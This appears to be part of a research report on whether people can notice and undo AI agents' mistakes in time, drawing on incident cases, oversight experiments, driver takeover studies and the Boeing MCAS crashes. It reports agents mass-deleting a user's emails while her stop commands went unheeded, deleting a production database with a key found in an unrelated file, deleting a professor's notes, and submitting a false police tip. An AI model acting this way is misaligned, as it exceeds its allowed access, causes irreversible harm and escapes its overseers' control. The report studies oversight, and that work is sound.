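The study's categories show which step failed, but not how long the earlier steps took. The table reconstructs the order of events in five cases. Four involve recent AI agents, and the fifth involves Michigan's unemployment-fraud system MiDAS, an older automated decision system whose decisions could still be undone for weeks.

| Case | Action | Noticed | Attempted correction | Outcome | Link that failed |
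|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Agent mass-deletes emails | While it was happening | Stop commands from a phone, then ending the process at the computer | More than 200 emails lost | Delivery of the stop command |
| PocketOS database, 24 April 2026 | Agent deletes the database and its backups in nine seconds | Within ten minutes | Appeal to the hosting company; restoring a three-month-old backup | Hosting company recovers the data by 27 April | Completion: the customer had no working undo path |
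| Baude's course notes, 4 November 2026 | Agent deletes a syllabus and a year of notes | On return from lunch | Restoring the files from Dropbox | All files recovered | None after the deletion |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Agent submits a false tip about a murder | Up to about two months later | Disclosure to the police and the public | Police mark the tip as spam | Noticing |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | System accuses claimants of fraud | Often after the deadline for appeals | Late challenges and lawsuits | State reverses most of the findings it reviews and pays a settlement | Sign: notices went to accounts that many people no longer checked |

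### A stop command that did not arrive

In the OpenClaw case, Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta, was overseeing the agent when it began to empty her inbox. It had handled a test inbox successfully for weeks and she had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had told the agent to confirm before acting.

Willison (2026) reproduced her post and a screenshot of the conversation on his blog. At 6:00 pm, when the agent was already running commands on her mailbox, she asked it what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. Most people would probably ask the same, but the agent can keep running commands while they ask.

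Her time to notice was short, and she understood the problem well enough to try to stop the agent. The delay came in acting. Her stop commands from the phone had failed, so her time to act depended on how far she was from one particular computer. If she had been on a train, the agent might have finished before she could reach it.

It is less clear why the deleted emails stayed lost. Wang and colleagues record the deletion as irreversible, but a command visible in the screenshot refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. The published accounts do not show whether the agent emptied the trash or deleted the emails another way.

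### One deletion with two undo windows

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how an AI agent deleted the company's database. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume, and found a key for the hosting company, Railway, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also permitted deletions. When asked about it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If it believed that, it would also have misjudged whether it needed a way to undo the deletion.

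Crane noticed quickly and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the volume's backups were stored on the volume itself and were deleted with it, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

According to Railway's account, his speed made so little difference because the agent used the programming interface, or API, which deleted the volume immediately and left no ordinary undo window. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a volume deleted through the company's website remained recoverable for 48 hours. With that window, a response within ten minutes would have left at least 47 hours and 50 minutes to recover the volume.

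Mistaken deletions were also easier to notice on Railway's website than through its API. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, and that only deletions made on the website could be undone for 48 hours and triggered an email with a restoration link. Software agents are more likely to use an API than to click through a website, so in this case the route they tend to take had the weaker protection.

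Railway recovered the PocketOS data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery, three days after the deletion. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane could neither see the disaster backups nor restore from them himself. He depended on Railway's staff, one of whom had told the earlier customer that nothing could be done.

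On the Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The files could be recovered over three days, but the firms needed the Saturday bookings by Saturday morning.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab does not mention whether API deletions now also trigger the email. Without the email, the longer window would help owners who notice a deletion on their own, as Crane did, more than owners whose databases nobody opens over the weekend.

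### A backup outside the agent's reach

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported on 6 November that Baude had recovered the files through Dropbox. According to Cross, Claude could not change Dropbox's version history.

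Baude was slower to notice than Crane and had no chance to stop the deletion, yet he lost nothing. Dropbox's standard plans allow at least 30 days to undo a deletion, so an hour's lunch would have used very little of that time. The developer in the September case described by Cross fared worse because the agent deleted the project's local Git history along with the files. PocketOS had likewise stored its ordinary backups in the volume that the agent deleted. An overseer who is often away therefore gains more from a backup the agent can't reach than from reacting a few minutes sooner.

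The agent also helped by reporting what it had done. A Russian news report, Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, adds that Baude returned to find a message from Claude admitting the mistake. Without that message, he would probably still have noticed within days that the syllabus was gone, since he was using it that term. But he might not have looked for the older notes until he next taught the course, possibly after the 30 days had passed.

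### A false tip that nobody was looking for

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by Claude on government websites. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that one was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip in July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

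Those two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to inform the police, and the reports do not separate them. Withdrawing the tip by phone takes a few minutes, so nearly all of that time passed before anyone called the police.

It is harder to establish how long the mistake could still be undone, because that depended on the police. Withdrawing the tip would have been fully effective until a detective acted on it, which might have happened the next morning or never. In this case the recipient's scepticism limited the damage. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal in its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents repetitions but does not make unnoticed messages easier to find.

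### Thirty days that many people missed

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with information from employers and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone on staff examining the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage of the lawsuit when it had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. MiDAS sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts and treated failure to answer within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts. The ordinary deadline for an appeal was 30 days, and some claimants learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages.

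Thirty days is too short for someone who has no reason to look, even though it is 86,400 times the 30 seconds that Gmail allows for cancelling an email. If a former claimant opened the account once every 90 days, and the notice arrived at a random point between visits, they would have a one in three chance of seeing it within 30 days.

Because staff did not review these findings, correcting them fell to the accused claimants, who had no training and often no sign that there was anything to correct. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

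The courts also had to consider how long people took to notice. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the period for suing the state began when the agency took the claimants' money rather than when it issued the notices. The same year, the federal court allowed people to proceed with their claim that the agency had denied them due process. The Michigan court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. This compensation came seven years or more after the original findings.

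### Mistakes that never reach a record

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, public records rarely include mistakes that an organisation caught internally or that nobody noticed, so the shortest and longest correction times are mostly missing. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes and overseers undo 900 of them in time. If 1% of the successes and half of the failures become public, a repository will contain 9 successes and 50 failures. A reader would conclude that people fail to undo 85% of mistakes, when the true figure is 10%. Mistakes that nobody ever notices bias the count in the opposite direction, because public incident records can't include them. Experiments can avoid both problems by planting errors and counting how many of them people miss.

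Even public incidents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues compared two repositories' records with "agent" in the title. One repository had 20 and the other had 16, but only six incidents were in both. If the two collected incidents independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53, so about 23 would be in neither. Both depend on the press, which makes them more likely to record the same incidents, so the real total is probably higher.

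Records can also be late or out of date. The AI Incident Database (2026) created its entry for the OpenClaw deletion on 18 June, almost four months after the event. Wang and colleagues date their copy of the data to the day before, and they cite the case from the other repository. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but omits the recovery. In Crane's account, 30 hours was how long he had been waiting for an answer from Railway, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

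Collecting more incident reports would not solve the problem of missing times, because reports seldom give all the times needed to calculate a time margin. Of the four recent cases, PocketOS comes closest, with nine seconds for the deletion, an upper limit of ten minutes for noticing it, and a date for the recovery. The published account of the Baude case gives the time to notice only as the length of a lunch. Wang and colleagues also point out that neither repository records whether an outcome could be undone, or how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm.

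## Experiments in which people supervise AI agents

Experiments with planted mistakes can measure how quickly people react to a problem in front of them or whether they notice one that produces no sign. In one experiment, people watching a robot could say "stop" if it went wrong, and they took about five seconds on average to halt an early mistake. In another, people who received code with a hidden defect fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases.

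### Silent errors in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in a program. In two tasks the agent's program was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed, and in the other two it failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

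In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's charges. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, which entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed, because the balance should have been zero. In another, the program merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only one of 12 people fixed that. The overall rate of 28 in 71, or 39%, therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

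In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.5 in the refund task, where the success rate was 75%, and 4.1 in the task with the classes, where it was 8%. Participants' confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

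Most participants did check the agent's work, but often not in a way that could reveal the defect.

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the mandatory checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. In 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

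Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who caught a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't prove that looking longer would have helped when participants missed one. Both times cover the whole task, so they don't measure how long participants took to notice a defect.

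After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The success rate then rose from 10 in 36 to 18 in 35. Participants were still about as likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more defects. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, people are seldom told which mistakes they have just missed.

A visible failure might also make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so they don't establish that a single success makes people careless again. If those people had fixed one more defect, the p-value of a simple exact test, which treats the tasks as independent, would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.14. The two counts add up to 13 of 35, but the paper reports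 an overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. That rate is almost the same as the 39% for silent defects that came before a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

Similar problems arise outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

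In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

The next study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which could explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

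The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and tested it against the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. When they caught a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the standard display and 230 seconds with the new one.

But judging by the published averages, participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study had so few participants that even the gain in speed is uncertain.

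Participants spent about as long on the wrong answers they accepted (252 and 234 seconds) as on those they caught. Because they only had to judge the answers, not repair them, this makes it more plausible that repairs account for some of the extra five minutes in the coding experiment. However, the soft limit may have evened out the times.

Someone who knows that a result is wrong still has to find the cause. In interviews and observations for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people usually dealt with an error by reading the agent's history from beginning to end. If each step takes ten seconds to read, an error at step 30 takes about five minutes to reach. The time needed to understand a mistake can therefore grow with the length of the run, even if the mistake is simple.

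### Errors while the agent is working

A person who watches an agent work can intervene before it finishes, but also has more to follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of supervision using dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 participants used eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. The supervision screen showed the agent's plan as text in one part and its actions in the other.

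In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising the agent. They avoided it less often in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way. The table shows five of the less successful cases.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
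| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer, so one person can change it by roughly eight to ten points. Participants reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone, so the improvement did not come from better awareness of the manipulation. They often avoided a dark pattern by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Operator asks for confirmation before some sensitive actions, and participants almost always looked closely when it did.

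Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the plan and the agent's screen, and often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. An overseer who is reading the plan can therefore miss an action shown on the screen. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Others looked only at what the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

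The participants watched recorded video, which they could pause. Skipping the rest of a recording counted as disagreeing with the agent. The experiment can therefore show what people objected to, but not whether they would have objected in time if the agent had been live.

The robot experiment in *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few to directly measure how long people take to interrupt an agent. Thirty-three people asked a robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates, and were told to say "stop" if it made a mistake. In two of every three trials, the robot picked up the wrong object or put the right object on the wrong plate. The robot's eyes, shown on a screen, turned towards whatever it was attending to. In half the trials, they also showed a mirror image of that object or place.

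| Mistake | Average time to "stop", plain eyes | Average time to "stop", mirrored eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object (early) | 5.52 s | 4.66 s |
| Wrong plate (late) | 15.76 s | 14.58 s |

These times run from the start of the robot's action, not from the moment the mistake became visible, so they are longer than the participants' reaction times. The extra ten seconds for late mistakes include the time the robot spent picking up the right object before carrying it to the wrong plate, so participants did not react ten seconds more slowly to those mistakes.

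The mirrored eyes gave an earlier sign because the robot looked at a plate before moving towards it. One person used this to stop a late mistake after only 4.29 seconds. According to Krüger and colleagues, most participants seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited until its arm movement confirmed the mistake. For these people, an earlier sign shortened the time to notice more than the time to "stop", because they used some of the time gained to make sure.

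The conditions were favourable because participants stood in front of the robot, knew what it was supposed to do and had no other task during those few seconds. Mistakes were also more common than successes. Studies of drivers and pilots measure reactions to rarer failures, in people who have been relying on automation for some time.

### Errors in actions that wait for approval

An agent can ask before it acts, so the overseer does not have to notice the action on their own. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge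 pass.

One group decided whether to allow each action. For another, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| Group | People | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Average time per decision |
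|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142.1 s ÷ 18 = 7.9 s |
| Decided on what the model passed on | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 120.0 s ÷ 10 = 12.0 s |
| Set standing rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 3,414.6 s ÷ 381 = 9.0 s |

The approval rate of about two thirds therefore applies only to people who had set standing rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the agent made a request. The rate excludes actions that a rule had already decided, and people who chose "never" might have refused those anyway. With automatic decisions included, 148 of 245 overreaching actions in this group (60%) still went ahead. Yan could not establish why this group approved more.

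Approving an overreaching action is not always a mistake. About 90% of people who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, and some may have been glad of the help. Cases where people acted against their own earlier answers are clearer. Before the simulated day began, participants had said whether an agent should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaching actions of a type they had said an agent should never take. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but their earlier answers were evidently not a reliable guide to what they would do.

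The times per decision are short because the request was already on the screen, so they include reading, deciding and clicking but hardly any time to notice the request. The group that had the model's help took longer per decision, perhaps because the model had removed the easy decisions. If the remaining ten decisions took equally long in both groups, the eight routine decisions took about (142.1 − 120.0) ÷ 8 = 2.8 seconds each.

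Participants reported a similarly strong sense of control in all three groups, although the standing rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. As in the coding experiment, how people felt about their supervision was a poor indicator of how well it worked. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the difference in blocking was similar with them excluded.

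### Slow noticing and never noticing

The times in these experiments are not directly comparable, because the clocks started and stopped at different points.

| Experiment | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The coding task begins | The participant hands in the program | 10.8 min if fixed, 5.8 min if missed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The participant starts reviewing an answer | The participant judges it | 230 to 271 s for wrong answers caught |
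| Krüger and colleagues | The robot begins its action | The participant says "stop" | 5.1 s for early mistakes |
| Yan | A request appears | The participant allows or denies it | 7.9 to 12.0 s |

These averages don't measure how long people take to correct silent errors, because they include only the people who noticed a mistake.

An overseer who notices mistakes slowly can at first look the same as one who never notices them. Suppose two overseers each correct 45% of an agent's mistakes within ten minutes. The first corrects all the rest within an hour, while the second never notices the rest. With a ten-minute undo window, recoverability is 45% for both. Extending the window to an hour raises it to 100% for the first overseer and leaves it at 45% for the second. A sign of the mistake, such as a failed check or a message from the agent, would help the second overseer.

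In the coding experiment, participants noticed the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks (45%), including two in which they fixed it without a targeted check. Because this is less than half, the median time to notice is infinite if we assume that nobody would ever have noticed the other defects.

That assumption may be too pessimistic. The experiment ended when participants handed in their work, so "never" means only "not before handing it in". In practice, a member might complain about a missing refund a week later, and somebody could then correct the program and the bill if the records still existed. Other defects might stay hidden for years. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to keep following the work after delivery and record when, if ever, someone discovers each error.

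Making errors visible changes what people have to do, but the coding experiment doesn't measure how well people respond to a warning they can ignore, such as a phone notification about a failed backup. Participants who saw a failure could not move on until the program passed the checks.

### Stakes, absence and a running clock

None of the participants risked losing their own files, money or reputation if an agent made a mistake. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on a serious task. People might therefore supervise agents better when the consequences are real. But participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

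The tasks in these experiments were also short, and the participants were present. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits of up to several minutes. Eleven said they switched to other work while the agent was running. One person reported often missing the moment a run finished despite watching for it.

Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that shows decisions the agent is making and lets the user discuss them without interrupting it. In an experiment, 16 participants spent less time away from the task and noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished result. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The experiment covered waits while an agent built a web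 application or generated a video. It did not test whether people would keep using the chat during an overnight run.

None of the experiments set a deadline after which a mistake became permanent. Yan's requests stayed open until someone answered them, and participants in the coding experiment handed in their work when they were satisfied. The five-minute limit on reviewing answers was only a reminder, and nothing happened to the answer when it passed. The robot experiment came closest, because the robot would eventually finish putting the object in the wrong place, but anyone could then have picked the object up again.

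To measure directly whether people can undo an agent's mistakes in time, researchers could plant a mistake, give people a set time to undo it, and let them leave the screen as they normally would. The deadline itself might change the result. In interviews before the coding experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less carefully when they were in a hurry. A visible countdown could therefore make people quicker to undo mistakes they notice but more likely to miss others.

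## Reaction times when automation fails in cars and aircraft

Driving researchers have long run experiments in which a person has a limited time to correct a failure before it does harm, but experiments of this kind are missing for software agents. Regulators use measured reaction times, or guesses, to decide how much time a driver or pilot must have. One guess, that airline pilots would respond to a certain fault within four seconds, preceded two crashes that killed 346 people.

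### How long drivers take to respond

When a car that is driving itself meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The **takeover time** runs from this request, or from the dangerous event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The **time budget**, which plays the same role as an undo window, runs from the same moment until the car hits the obstacle or reaches the limit of what the automation can do.

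*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among averages, so individual drivers' times varied more.

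Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions on reaction time. Its baseline is a driver who is looking away from the road, has free hands and hears an urgent request to take over, with no other traffic to consider. The table shows the predicted average reaction time when one of these conditions changes.

| Situation | Predicted average takeover time |
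|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

Practice also shortened drivers' reaction times by about a second between their first and second takeovers in an experiment. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

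Urgency complicates the working definition of recoverability, because the time people take to correct a mistake depends partly on how long they have. Drivers who have more time to respond take longer, because they first check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. A correction time measured under one deadline therefore may not hold under another. For example, some people who take ten minutes to restore a file when they have all day could probably do it in two.

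The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If 19 drivers respond after three seconds and the twentieth is asleep, the published average is three seconds, although no time budget would be long enough for all 20. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response endangers no one. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, and their average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but these were test drivers whose job was to watch for failures.

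### Drivers who were not in a hurry

Most of these studies confronted drivers with an emergency. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is wrong, for example when the car is about to leave the motorway. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, once while monitoring the automation and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol prompted them to hand over control or take it back. They were to comply only when they felt it was safe.

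Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the full range of times for taking back control:

| | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the automation | 1.98 s | 4.57 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 3.18 s | 6.06 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about a second and a half to the median response time. The slowest response, however, came from a driver who had no other task and was supposed to be monitoring. These drivers had also received a similar request within the previous minute or so, which would make the next one easy to recognise.

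In both conditions, most response times are close together, but a few are very long. If a designer allows only the median time, half of the drivers will respond too late, and an extra second or two may still not be enough for the slowest. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of response times. Some drivers won't respond however long they have, so designers also have to decide what the car does in that case.

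### From first movement to regained control

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding why the car asked for help. Researchers therefore distinguish the first glance at the road, the first hand on the wheel and the first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, counts only the deliberate input as the end of the takeover time. Studies commonly detect this input when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. The time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they are ready.

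Even the first deliberate input comes before the driver has dealt with the problem. Many experiments allow seven seconds, and most distracted drivers can brake or steer within that time, but one of the studies behind this figure found that they were still poorly aware of the traffic around them. Liang and colleagues propose dividing the time budget into two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

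In ten studies that recommended a time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the buffer left for the driver to steer around the obstacle or stop averaged 6.00 seconds. More than two thirds of the recommended time was therefore for what happens after the first response. The same division would make sense for undoing an agent's mistakes, because the moment the overseer opens the backup menu is easy to record, but the restore may have hardly begun by then.

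Hurrying people can worsen their control after they take over. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian, 2026), 37 drivers used a system that steered for them until the car ahead braked, leaving three or five seconds before a collision. With three seconds, drivers responded faster but steered more erratically afterwards. A demanding memory task had no consistent effect on either measure, perhaps because braking for the car ahead is so well practised that it needs little thought, unlike working out which of an agent's 40 file changes was wrong.

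A longer warning is not always better, however. Liang and colleagues found that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, and their alertness can fall while nothing happens.

### The ten-second rule for cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and brings itself to a stop, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

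Ten seconds is more than double the median for Eriksson's monitoring drivers, but well below the slowest times in both of his conditions. The comparison doesn't show how many real drivers would be too late, because his drivers had no deadline and an insistent alarm would presumably have hurried them. The rule also allows for slow drivers, who can still take over while the car is braking. From 70 mph, a car braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes about 7.8 seconds to stop. It would therefore be stationary about 18 seconds after the request, before the slowest driver in either condition had reacted. A stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous, though less so than one that nobody is driving.

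The regulation also makes it likely that someone is there to hear the alarm. The car must ask the driver to take over if the seat is empty for more than a second or the seat belt comes undone. It must also monitor the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. These checks don't establish that the driver understands the traffic, and the request ends when the driver switches the system off, even if they have seen little of the road.

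In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. A separate amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation No. 157.

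### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the nose was too high, and it relied on a single sensor to measure this. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. When a pilot countered the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later.

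Pilots already had a procedure for a malfunctioning stabilizer. They were to hold the control column firmly and, if the movement continued, flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. They could then move the stabilizer by hand, using a wheel beside their seats. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise the problem and use this procedure, although its pilot manuals did not describe MCAS.

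The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. MCAS moves the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it moves it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completes the full 2.5-degree movement within ten.

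According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the simulations that Boeing used to judge the hazard also left out the sensor failure and reproduced only the stabilizer movement it would cause. A false sensor reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in the accidents therefore had to diagnose several problems that pointed to different checklists, rather than the single problem in the simulations.

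### Three flights with the same fault

MCAS misfired on three flights, and the crews' responses differed.

| Flight | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | After several minutes | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Never | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer | Crashed, killing 157 |

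On the first flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who eventually used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. The crew did not tell the airline's engineers about the stall warning or their use of the switches. The same aircraft took off the next morning with the fault still present.

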